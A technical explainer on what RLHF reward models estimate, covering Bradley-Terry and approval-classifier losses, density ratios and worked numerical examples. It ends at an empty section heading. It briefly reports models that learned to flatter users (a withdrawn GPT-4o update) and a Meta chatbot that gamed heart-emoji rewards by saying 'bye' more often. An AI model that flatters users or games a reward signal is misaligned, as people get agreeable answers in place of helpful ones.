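# What a preference reward model actually estimates

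## How reward models are trained from comparisons and approvals

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. AI developers train it on judgements of responses, made by people or by other AI systems, and then adjust a language model so that its responses get higher numbers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned a public base model into an assistant in eight stages of training. The last stage uses a reward model because the quality of open-ended answers can't be checked mechanically. This stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 39% to 53%.

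A *prompt* is the text a language model has to answer, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and a *response* is one complete answer. For each prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses $y$. The literature calls a model in this role a *policy* and writes it as $\pi(y \mid x)$.

The *pool* is the distribution that supplies the responses judges see. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT and the template for most later work, reports that most of its comparisons involved outputs of earlier, supervised versions of the model. So the pool is often a policy or a mixture of several, but it need not be the policy that the reward will later train. The Amazon team used a reward model that other people had already published, so none of the responses it was trained on came from the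 model the team was about to improve.

### From language model to scorer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long vector at each one. A final layer turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a linear map from the vector to one number. They usually take the number at the last token of the response, when the network has processed the whole text. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a reward model of this kind built on a 72-billion-parameter language model. The InstructGPT team used a model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

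*RRC* (2026) distinguishes these "discriminative" reward models from "generative" ones, which write out a judgement in words. The losses below apply to discriminative models.

The judgements are rough. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes other ways to collect judgements, such as side-by-side comparisons that allow ties, an eight-point scale, and a thumbs up or down. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone reduces the comparisons to one chosen and one rejected response. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that many preference labels come from language models acting as judges rather than from people.

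### The loss on pairs

The standard way to learn from pairs goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern version from it in two steps. Suppose each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

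$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}, \quad\text{or } \sigma(r_i-r_j) \text{ for short, with } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward model $r(x,y)$ supplies the scores, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

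$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the chosen response is ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability the model gives to the judge's choice, which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) observes, the correction fades to nothing once the model is confident, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change it.

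The formula looks simpler in terms of *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance has 2.2, and a 10% chance has −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and the logistic function turns them back into probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that a judge prefers the first response to the second.

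The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding an arbitrary amount $c(x)$ that varies by prompt does not change the loss either. The comparisons therefore leave this *prompt offset* undetermined, and practitioners who want a zero have to choose one. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by its own contractors averaged 0. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the original language model.

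### The loss on single responses

Often there is no pair. A user reads one answer and presses a button, or doesn't. The data are then single responses with a label $z$, equal to 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the ordinary one for logistic regression:

$$L_{\text{single}} = -\,z \log \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big).$$

Here the logistic function acts on the score itself. The score is the model's estimate of the log-odds that this response, on its own, earns approval, so a score of 0 has a fixed meaning, an even chance of approval. A reward model of this sort is an *approval classifier*. *RLBFF* (2025) also uses log-odds as the reward. Its reward model answers yes or no to whether a response satisfies a stated principle, and the reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Because those two probabilities add up to nearly 1, the reward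 is approximately the log-odds of "yes".

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an approval classifier that Meta trained on real traffic from its Meta AI chatbot. The classifier predicts whether a user will attach a heart emoji to a message. Users attach one to only about one message in a thousand, so the team assembled a million examples and oversampled the messages with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data.

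They also ran a small experiment to test whether the choice of loss matters. They trained one model on a public set of paired comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a second model, they randomly discarded one response from each pair, labelled the remaining response 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, and used the single-response loss. On held-out pairs, the second model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the winner. This is encouraging for anyone who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two models may still have learned different functions, because accuracy on pairs depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the difference.

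### How training uses the score

The "how much" matters as soon as a policy trains on the score. The usual objective, here in the form that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

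The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty appeared in the 2019 paper, and the InstructGPT team kept it to stop the policy from over-exploiting the reward model's errors.

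The objective combines reward and divergence in one sum, so the scale of the reward matters. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but distorts the gaps between scores will produce a different policy. In the closed form of the best policy, the reward appears inside an exponential, so these gaps strongly affect the relative probabilities of responses.

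### What the score might mean

A low loss on fresh data shows that the score predicts the labels in this dataset, on responses from this pool, but not what function the score is. Comparisons from human annotators and AI labellers may not come from the hidden strengths that Bradley and Terry assumed, so Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, question the textbook answer that the model recovers those strengths. They instead ask what training extracts from the data. The *target* of the loss is the function that training would reach with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Under some conditions, this target is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is how many times more probable a response is under one distribution than under another. Whoever collects the data influences both distributions.

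People who use reward models mostly describe the score more loosely, for example as quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* treats it as a proxy for the "quality" of a response (the quotation marks are the paper's). If the score measured quality, a better answer to one prompt would outscore a worse answer to another. Chang and colleagues ran a published reward model over three public datasets and found that the *rejected* answers in one averaged 12.08, while the *chosen* answers in another averaged −4.23. Some of that gap may be real, since the answers in the first dataset are far longer and the two datasets contain different kinds of conversation. But the pairwise loss never compares answers to different prompts, so training on it cannot distinguish a real gap from a prompt offset. Chang and colleagues tell readers to compare scores only within a dataset.

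People also read the score as a probability of approval, which is nearly correct for an approval classifier but wrong for a Bradley-Terry model. Lambert writes that reward models in RLHF output a probability that the input is "of high quality", and glosses this as being the chosen answer of a pair. An approval classifier's score is a log-odds, which the logistic function converts into a probability of approval in the training data, where hearts may be a hundred times more common than in real life. Applying the same function to single Bradley-Terry scores would give the average rejected answer in the first dataset, which scored 12.08, a better than 99.99% chance of approval, and the average chosen answer in the second, which scored −4.23, a chance of about 1.4%. Only the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores on the same prompt converts into a probability, which is the chance that one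 answer is preferred to the other.

Neither comparisons nor approvals record strength of feeling, so the score doesn't measure how much people like a response. If every judge slightly prefers one answer, the log-odds of preferring it are infinite, and the loss will keep pushing the two scores apart. If 60% of judges love it and the rest slightly prefer the other, the gap should settle at about 0.4. How much people like a response can also differ from how good it is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explains that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

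Meta's experiment measured a similar split, using separate reward models for hearts and for helpfulness. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, since messages with that word had been twice as likely as others to get a heart.

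Hearts and expert comparisons give different rewards because users and annotators were answering different questions. Less obviously, the same raters, with the same opinions and the same question, could produce different rewards if someone chose different responses for them to judge. A very small example is enough to check this by hand.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks a factual question and only three responses are possible. Response *a* is accurate and short, response *b* is accurate but padded with things the user did not ask about, and response *c* is wrong. The pool produces them with fixed probabilities, and a rater who sees one of them approves it with a probability that depends on the response. Some raters approve *c* because they don't know the answer and don't look it up.

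| Response | Description | Probability in the pool | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | accurate and short | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *b* | accurate and padded | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *c* | wrong | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The *base rate*, the share of positives among all the judged responses, is $0.2\times0.8 + 0.5\times0.6 + 0.3\times0.2 = 0.52$. The raters' opinions are all in the last column. A policy that pads its answers one time in ten instead of every other time could produce a different base rate, even if the raters' opinions of *a*, *b* and *c* stayed the same.

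## What a trained classifier estimates

Bayes' rule is enough to find the target of an approval classifier. Fix one prompt, and suppose that the positives in the training data come from a distribution $p_+(y)$ and the negatives from another, $p_-(y)$. Let $\rho$ be the base rate of the training data. A random training example is then a positive with text $y$ with probability $\rho\,p_+(y)$, and a negative with text $y$ with probability $(1-\rho)\,p_-(y)$. The first divided by the second is the odds that $y$ is a positive, and taking logarithms gives

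$$\log\frac{P(z=1\mid y)}{P(z=0\mid y)} \;=\; \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} \;+\; \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The left side is the output of the best possible classifier. The first term on the right is the log density ratio of positives to negatives, and the second is the log-odds of the base rate. If a response is three times as common among the positives as among the negatives, and half the data are positives, the best classifier outputs log 3, about 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the response is a positive.

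The second term is the same for every response. With $K$ negatives for each positive, $\rho$ is $1/(K+1)$ and the term equals $-\log K$. Going from one negative per positive to eight therefore lowers every log-odds by $\log 8$, about 2.08, without changing the differences between responses. Adding $\log K$ back recovers the log ratio. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, a 2026 paper on predicting which observations follow one another, builds this correction into the loss. It subtracts $\log K$ from the score before applying the logistic function, so the unshifted score estimates the log ratio.

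### Why the logistic loss reaches this target

Imagine unlimited data, and collect every copy of one response. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the copies are positives. If the model gives this response the score $s$, its average loss on the copies is

$$-\eta\log\sigma(s) - (1-\eta)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big),$$

and the slope of this expression in $s$ is simply $\sigma(s)-\eta$. The slope is negative while the predicted probability is too low and positive once it is too high, so the loss has a single minimum, where the prediction equals the true fraction. For response *a* in the running example, which 80% of raters approve, a score of 0 costs 0.69 on average, a score of 3 costs 0.65, and the correct log-odds of 1.39 cost 0.50. Overconfidence is expensive here because one rater in five disapproves.

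An unrestricted model can set the score of each response separately, so the total loss reaches its minimum only when every score is right. A loss that counted mistakes would not have this property, because scores of 0.1, 1.39 and 50 all give the same guess about response *a* and are wrong 20% of the time.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

The use of classifiers to estimate density ratios is older than reward models. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) cites a 1998 paper by Qin as an early example. A classifier's odds, multiplied by the number of negatives and divided by the number of positives, estimate the ratio of two densities directly. This avoids estimating each density separately and dividing, where a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. Ordinary classification software is sufficient.

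Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used classification to fit models that give each data point, such as an image, a positive number that is only proportional to its probability. Getting actual probabilities requires dividing these numbers by their total over all possible images, which usually can't be computed. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) point out in a longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, that treating the total as another parameter and maximising the likelihood doesn't work either, because the likelihood grows without limit as that parameter shrinks.

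They trained the model to tell real data from artificial noise. A model that inflates all its probabilities starts to classify noise as data, which raises the loss, so minimizing the loss gives the unknown constant its correct value. They proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the loss has no other optimum, provided the noise can occur wherever the data can.

NCE can recover the data distribution because its noise comes from a distribution with a known formula. With $K$ noise samples per real one, the classifier's log-odds are $\log p_{\text{data}} - \log p_{\text{noise}} - \log K$, and the last two terms are known. Suppose the data come from the pool in the running example, $K = 8$, and the noise gives each of the three responses probability 1/3. The log-odds for *a* settle at −2.59. Adding log 8 and log 1/3 gives −1.61, the logarithm of 0.2, which is the correct probability.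 If the noise produced *a* 60% of the time, the log-odds would settle at −3.18, and adding log 8 and log 0.6 would again give −1.61.

So the choice of noise affects only how accurate the estimate is. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, and as much of it as the available computation allows. They also show that the choice matters less as the amount of noise grows.

Later work often left out the division. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, discuss word2vec, a 2013 method that learns vectors for words by distinguishing a word's real neighbours from random words. If the random words appear at their ordinary frequencies, the word2vec score estimates, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more common a word is near another word than in general. A word like "the" therefore doesn't score higher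 just because it is common everywhere. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) gives the same interpretation of models that match images with captions.

A reward model is like word2vec in this respect, except that usually nobody could do the division. The density of disapproved responses depends on the raters' approvals, which are what the classifier is supposed to learn. There is no formula for the density of rejected answers written by people. A language model assigns a computable probability to each of its outputs, so a developer who took all the negatives from one known model could divide out their density, but the standard losses don't include this step. Collecting more negatives only makes the estimate of the ratio to those negatives more precise.

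In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the connection to NCE explicit. They train a reward model to score a genuine web caption above an edited copy, which might change a red fence to a blue one. Their loss compares responses rather than labelling each one separately, and Pukdee and colleagues also link such pairwise losses to NCE under some conditions. For most comparisons in Li and colleagues' loss, the ideal score is, up to scale and a constant, the log ratio of a caption's probability among genuine captions to its probability under the editing process, so the choice of edits determines part of the reward.

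### Approved against disapproved, and approved against all

In the running example, raters approve 52% of draws from the pool. Response *a* makes up 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.52, or about 31%, of the approved draws, and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.48, or about 8%, of the disapproved ones.

| Response | Share of approved | Share of disapproved | Log ratio, approved to disapproved | Log-odds of approval | Log ratio, approved to all |
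|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.308 | 0.083 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| *b* | 0.577 | 0.417 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| *c* | 0.115 | 0.500 | −1.47 | −1.39 | −0.96 |

A classifier that learns from approved and disapproved draws in their natural proportions has the fifth column as its target. Each entry is the log ratio in the fourth column plus the base-rate term, log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. The pool drops out of the sum. If $A(y)$ is the chance that a rater approves $y$, the pool's probability for $y$ appears as a factor in both densities and cancels, so the ratio is

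$$\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} = \frac{A(y)}{1-A(y)}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

Adding the base-rate term then removes the last factor, which leaves the log-odds of $A(y)$. If the policy behind the pool stops padding, changing the probabilities to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the base rate rises to 0.60 and the log ratios fall to 0.98, 0.00 and −1.79. The base-rate term rises to 0.41, so the sums are still 1.39, 0.41 and −1.39.

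Dividing out the negatives, as in NCE, would spoil this reward. It would leave the logarithm of the second column, which is highest for the padded answer *b* because the pool produces it so often. A reward model should favour what raters approve of, rather than what is common among approved responses.

Many products record only approvals. A user who didn't press the heart button may have disliked the answer, or may never have noticed the button. A developer can then contrast approved responses with random draws from all traffic, approved ones included. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. With equal numbers of both kinds the base-rate term is zero, and the target is

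$$\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_{\text{pool}}(y)} = \log\frac{A(y)}{\rho},$$

which gives the last column of the table. As Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, note, multiplying the ratio by the base rate recovers the probability of a positive. For *a*, the ratio is 1.54, and 1.54 × 0.52 is 0.8 again. But the developer has to know the base rate from somewhere else, and an approvals-only record may not reveal it.

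In this design, no response can score above −log 0.52, or about 0.65, because raters can't approve a response more than 100% of the time, but scores have no lower limit. The ceiling shrinks the gaps between high-scoring responses proportionally more than those between low-scoring ones. *a* leads *b* by 0.98 in the first design and 0.29 in the second, while *b* leads *c* by 1.79 and 1.10. Changing $\beta$ can't undo this, because it multiplies every gap by the same number. At $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by 2.67 under the first reward and 1.33 under the second. When approvals are as rare as the hearts at Meta, about one message in a thousand, the two designs nearly agree, up to a constant, because the log-odds and the logarithm of such a small probability are almost equal.

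Labeling mistakes also change the target, because the derivation applies to the recorded labels. *CleanRM* (2026) studies reward models trained on single responses when some labels are flipped, with a probability that can depend on the response. If 10% of labels flipped at random in the example, the recorded approval rate would be 74% instead of 80% for *a*, and 26% instead of 20% for *c*. The gap between their scores would shrink from 2.77 to 2.09, however much data the developer collected.

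When the data cover many prompts, the joint density ratio of prompt and response is the ratio for the prompt, $p_+(x)/p_-(x)$, times the ratio for the response given the prompt. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up data are mostly writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly coding prompts, so a classifier can do well just by recognising code. Jung, Han and colleagues estimate the prompt ratio with a second, small classifier, using the same Bayes derivation, and use that ratio to reweight the thumbs-down examples.

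### When positives and negatives hardly overlap

Estimating any of these targets assumes that every response found among the positives also occurs at least occasionally among the negatives. It also assumes enough data and a model flexible enough to represent the target. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give an extreme example of failed overlap, in which the data are always above zero and the noise is always below zero. A classifier can separate the two perfectly, but the distribution of the data can't be inferred from it.

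Partial failures are more common. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate their density ratio poorly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the *density chasm*. In the paper's experiments, it happened once the KL divergence passed about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

The loss barely changes when the model underestimates a large log ratio. Suppose the true log ratio at some response is 20, the data are balanced, and the model's score is 10. The model gives a positive there a probability above 0.9999, so raising the score to 20 would reduce the loss on that example by less than 0.00005. Only negatives with the same text could distinguish a true value of 10 from 20 or 40, and at a log ratio of 20 they are 485 million times rarer than the positives. Rhodes and colleagues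 showed the problem with two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. They fitted a classifier of exactly the right form, with one free parameter and 10,000 samples, and the estimate was still far from the true value. Over the range they plotted, each time the amount of data was multiplied by a given factor, the error fell by only about the same fixed amount.

Twenty nats is a small divergence for text. If two writers' next-token probabilities differ by 0.1 nats per token on average, a 200-token answer is enough to reach it. A reward model that contrasts human-written answers with a language model's answers may well face a chasm. Contrasting approved and disapproved responses drawn from one pool is much safer, since any response that raters approve sometimes but not always appears in both distributions. In the running example, the divergence of the approved from the disapproved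 distribution is only 0.42 nats.

Contrasting approved responses with all draws is safer still, because all draws include the approved ones. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends a ratio of this kind for comparing generative models. The ratio of one distribution to an equal mixture of both can't exceed 2, whereas the plain ratio of two bell curves can become extremely large as they move apart. The drawback is that this bound also limits how high a response can score.

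Li and colleagues found a related problem with a reward model. When they used captions of other images as the only negatives, training accuracy reached 99%, but the trained model did worse on a benchmark than the untrained one. They attribute this to the model using length and style as a shortcut. A caption of the wrong image is so easy to reject that the loss does little to train the model to check details. Negatives made by editing one word of the right caption are harder to reject and produce a more useful reward.

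Telescoping is a remedy for the chasm itself. It inserts intermediate distributions $m_1, m_2, \dots$ between the two and writes the ratio as a product:

$$\frac{p_+}{p_-} = \frac{p_+}{m_1}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_2}\cdots\frac{m_k}{p_-}.$$

Each factor compares two similar distributions, which are hard to tell apart, so a classifier trained on them learns their ratio accurately. The log ratios sum to the log of the overall ratio. To make intermediate samples, Rhodes and colleagues either average pairs of data points or combine part of one with part of another. The second method also works for discrete data. Newer methods follow a continuous path between the two distributions and usually require slow numerical integration, which *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces with a single step.

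Some difficulties remain even when training is easier. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the average log ratio of two densities over samples from a third distribution. If the reward is a log density ratio, a policy's average reward is such a quantity, with the policy as the third distribution. They prove that, for a given number of samples, uncertainty about this average grows with the distance between the two densities, even for someone who knows both perfectly. They acknowledge that the bound is weak, but it applies to every method, including telescoping.

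### Real networks never reach the target

In practice, nobody has unlimited data or an unrestricted model. Sugiyama and colleagues report a proof that logistic regression is the best of a broad class of ratio estimators if the model has the right form, but they note that in practice it won't. A very flexible network can instead overfit. Most responses appear in the data once, with one label, so the training loss is lowest when every approved response scores plus infinity and every disapproved one minus infinity. Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call a similar failure "train-loss hacking" and propose a correction to the loss. Reward models avoid the worst of this because developers stop training early and because the network gives similar responses similar scores, but neither guarantees the right ratio.

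The complaint is right about the exact numbers, but a restricted model still has a target, often a density ratio for a coarser description of the responses. Suppose that *c* is as short as *a*, and that the network can't check facts and can only distinguish short answers from padded ones. Short answers make up half of the pool, and raters approve 44% of them, because the wrong ones lower the average. The best score the network can give both *a* and *c* is therefore the log-odds of 0.44, about −0.24, while *b* keeps its score of 0.41. A policy trained on this reward would learn to pad, although every rater preference in the example favours the short, accurate answer over the padded one.

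The result also depends on the pool again. With the less padded pool from before (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3), raters approve 60% of the short answers, the same rate as for *b*, so the preference for padding disappears. The cancellation in the first design therefore holds only to the extent that the network can tell the responses apart.

The loss also imposes a condition that holds even when the classifier falls short of the ideal. Let $h(y)$ be the vector of features that enters the reward model's last, linear layer. Once training has settled, and ignoring any penalty on the weights, the average of $(\sigma(r(y))-z)\,h(y)$ over the training data is zero. This means that predicted and actual approvals have the same total when weighted by any feature. If one feature is the number of words, for example, the predicted total of approved words equals the actual total. If the layer includes a constant term,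 even a crude classifier's average predicted probability equals the base rate of approval in its training data.

Li and colleagues provide a test of the theory's prediction that different negatives produce different rewards. Their reward model is about as restricted as one can be, since they train only a final linear layer, which has 2,048 weights at the smallest size. They also acknowledge that their negatives, which are edited captions, violate the overlap condition. They sorted these captions by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the edit, and trained one reward model on each half. The two models had similar accuracy on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, so the choice of negatives affected the reward even far from the theory's ideal conditions.

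The same paper also reports a result that supports the sceptics. With the same recipe for negatives, the reward rose with length at one model size and fell with it at another. The edits had left the length unchanged in two thirds of the pairs and shortened the negative by about 5% in the rest, so the data contained little information about length. When positives and negatives barely differ on a feature, the density ratio is a poor guide to how a real network's reward will vary with it.

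## What training on pairs estimates

The target of an approval classifier depends on what fraction of the copies of one response are positives. Pairs call for a slightly different count. Take all the training pairs in which two particular responses to a prompt appear together, and work out how often each of them is the chosen one. Pukdee and colleagues call these fractions the *conditional preference distribution*. Write $P(y,y')$ for the probability that a training pair for this prompt has $y$ as its chosen response and $y'$ as its rejected one. When the two appear together, the probability that $y$ is the chosen one is

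$$\omega(y \succ y') = \frac{P(y,y')}{P(y,y')+P(y',y)}.$$

This definition covers pairs in which a person picked the winner and pairs that nobody judged because an engineer had decided in advance that answers from one source would count as chosen.

A Bradley-Terry model can match these fractions exactly if there are scores whose differences equal the log-odds of $\omega$:

$$\log\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = r(y)-r(y').$$

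Such scores don't always exist. For three responses, they exist only if the log-odds of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* add up to zero, because two score differences determine the third. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared items.

### Chosen and rejected responses from separate sources

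Suppose that the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one from $p_-$, and that the two draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. Then $P(y,y') = p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, and

$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

The logarithm of the right side is a difference of two terms, and each term involves only one response. So the scores exist, and the target is

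$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

This is the main theorem of Pukdee and colleagues. The log density ratio is the same as for single responses, but an arbitrary prompt offset $c(x)$ replaces the base-rate term.

In the running example, suppose an engineer builds pairs from the earlier approvals by independently drawing one approved and one disapproved response. The pair with *a* chosen and *b* rejected has probability 0.308 × 0.417, or 0.128. The reverse has probability 0.577 × 0.083, or 0.048. Among pairs containing both, *a* is therefore chosen 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.98. The approval classifier gave the same gap between *a* and *b* (1.39 against 0.41). The pairs recover every gap between responses but not the zero point.

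The offset has the advantage that a reward model trained on pairs can't lower its loss by recognising code, as a classifier could in the thumbs-up data that Jung and colleagues imagined. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so every prompt is equally common among the chosen and rejected responses. The drawback is that scores for different prompts have no common scale. Even fixing the average score over the whole dataset at zero doesn't create one, because higher scores on one prompt can balance lower scores on another.

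Comparing responses to different prompts is one way to create a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that there is no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another, but someone would have to judge, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

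Sun and colleagues also point out that there are few comparisons within each prompt. A typical dataset compares each response only once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A reward model can estimate scores only because the network gives similar texts similar scores, so comparing one pair also informs the scores of other responses.

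### When a judge labels the pair

Most preference data instead come from a judge choosing between two responses produced by a model. According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model then assumes that each response has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula results if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, while a normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model. Under Thurstone's model, a utility gap of 1 gives log-odds of 1.67 and a gap of 2 gives 3.76, more than twice as much, so the log-odds don't add up as Bradley-Terry requires. Judges who always pick the higher total can therefore still violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, though not by much.

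If the assumption holds with latent scores $s(y)$, then $\omega(y\succ y') = \sigma(s(y)-s(y'))$, and training recovers $s$ plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. The pool affects how often two responses are compared but not the probability that one is preferred to the other, so the target does not depend on the pool.

The chosen and rejected responses aren't independent draws, because whether *b* is chosen depends on whether the judge saw it next to *a* or next to *c*. The formula from the last subsection therefore doesn't apply, and $s$ need not be the log ratio of chosen to rejected responses.

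We can measure the size of the error with a judge who prefers *a* to *b* 73% of the time, *b* to *c* 86% and *a* to *c* 94%. These fractions come from the engineer's pairs and match latent scores of 1.39 for *a*, 0.41 for *b* and −1.39 for *c*. We draw two responses from the pool, discard the pair if they are identical, and otherwise let the judge choose. We then count how often each response is chosen and rejected, first with the original pool (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and then with the less padded one (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

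| Response | Judge's latent score | Log ratio of chosen to rejected, original pool | Log ratio of chosen to rejected, less padded pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.39 | 1.43 | 2.07 |
| *b* | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| *c* | −1.39 | −2.00 | −2.57 |

The judge's gap between *a* and *b* is 0.98. The log ratio is 0.93 with one pool and 2.20 with the other, although the judge's opinions are the same in both. The Bradley-Terry loss recovers 0.98 with both pools.

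Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse to their theorem, for preferences rather than datasets. If a Bradley-Terry model fits $\omega$, then some dataset with independent draws has the same $\omega$. One can be constructed by drawing the rejected response from any distribution $\mu$ that covers all the responses, and the chosen response with probability proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. The log ratio of the two distributions is then $r$ plus a constant. If $\mu$ is the distribution of disapproved responses in the running example, this construction gives the distribution of approved ones. The engineer's pairs and the judge's pairs therefore contain the same preferences and train the same reward, although only the engineer's pairs have independent draws.

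Independence is sufficient for a Bradley-Terry representation but not necessary, since the judge above has one without it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) therefore overstates the role of independence by calling it "exactly the condition" for such a representation.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, run into the same problem starting from pairs that a Bradley-Terry judge has labelled. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model by applying the pairwise loss to the policy itself, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Pan and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that chosen and rejected responses are independent, and conclude that DPO in effect uses the log ratio of their distributions as its reward. With the less padded pool and $\beta=1$,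 their formula predicts that training multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by 9, but the actual minimum of the loss multiplies them by 2.67. The formula is right for pairs whose two halves come from separate sources, and Pan and colleagues test their practical advice in experiments that don't rely on the formula.

### Sorting the common kinds of data

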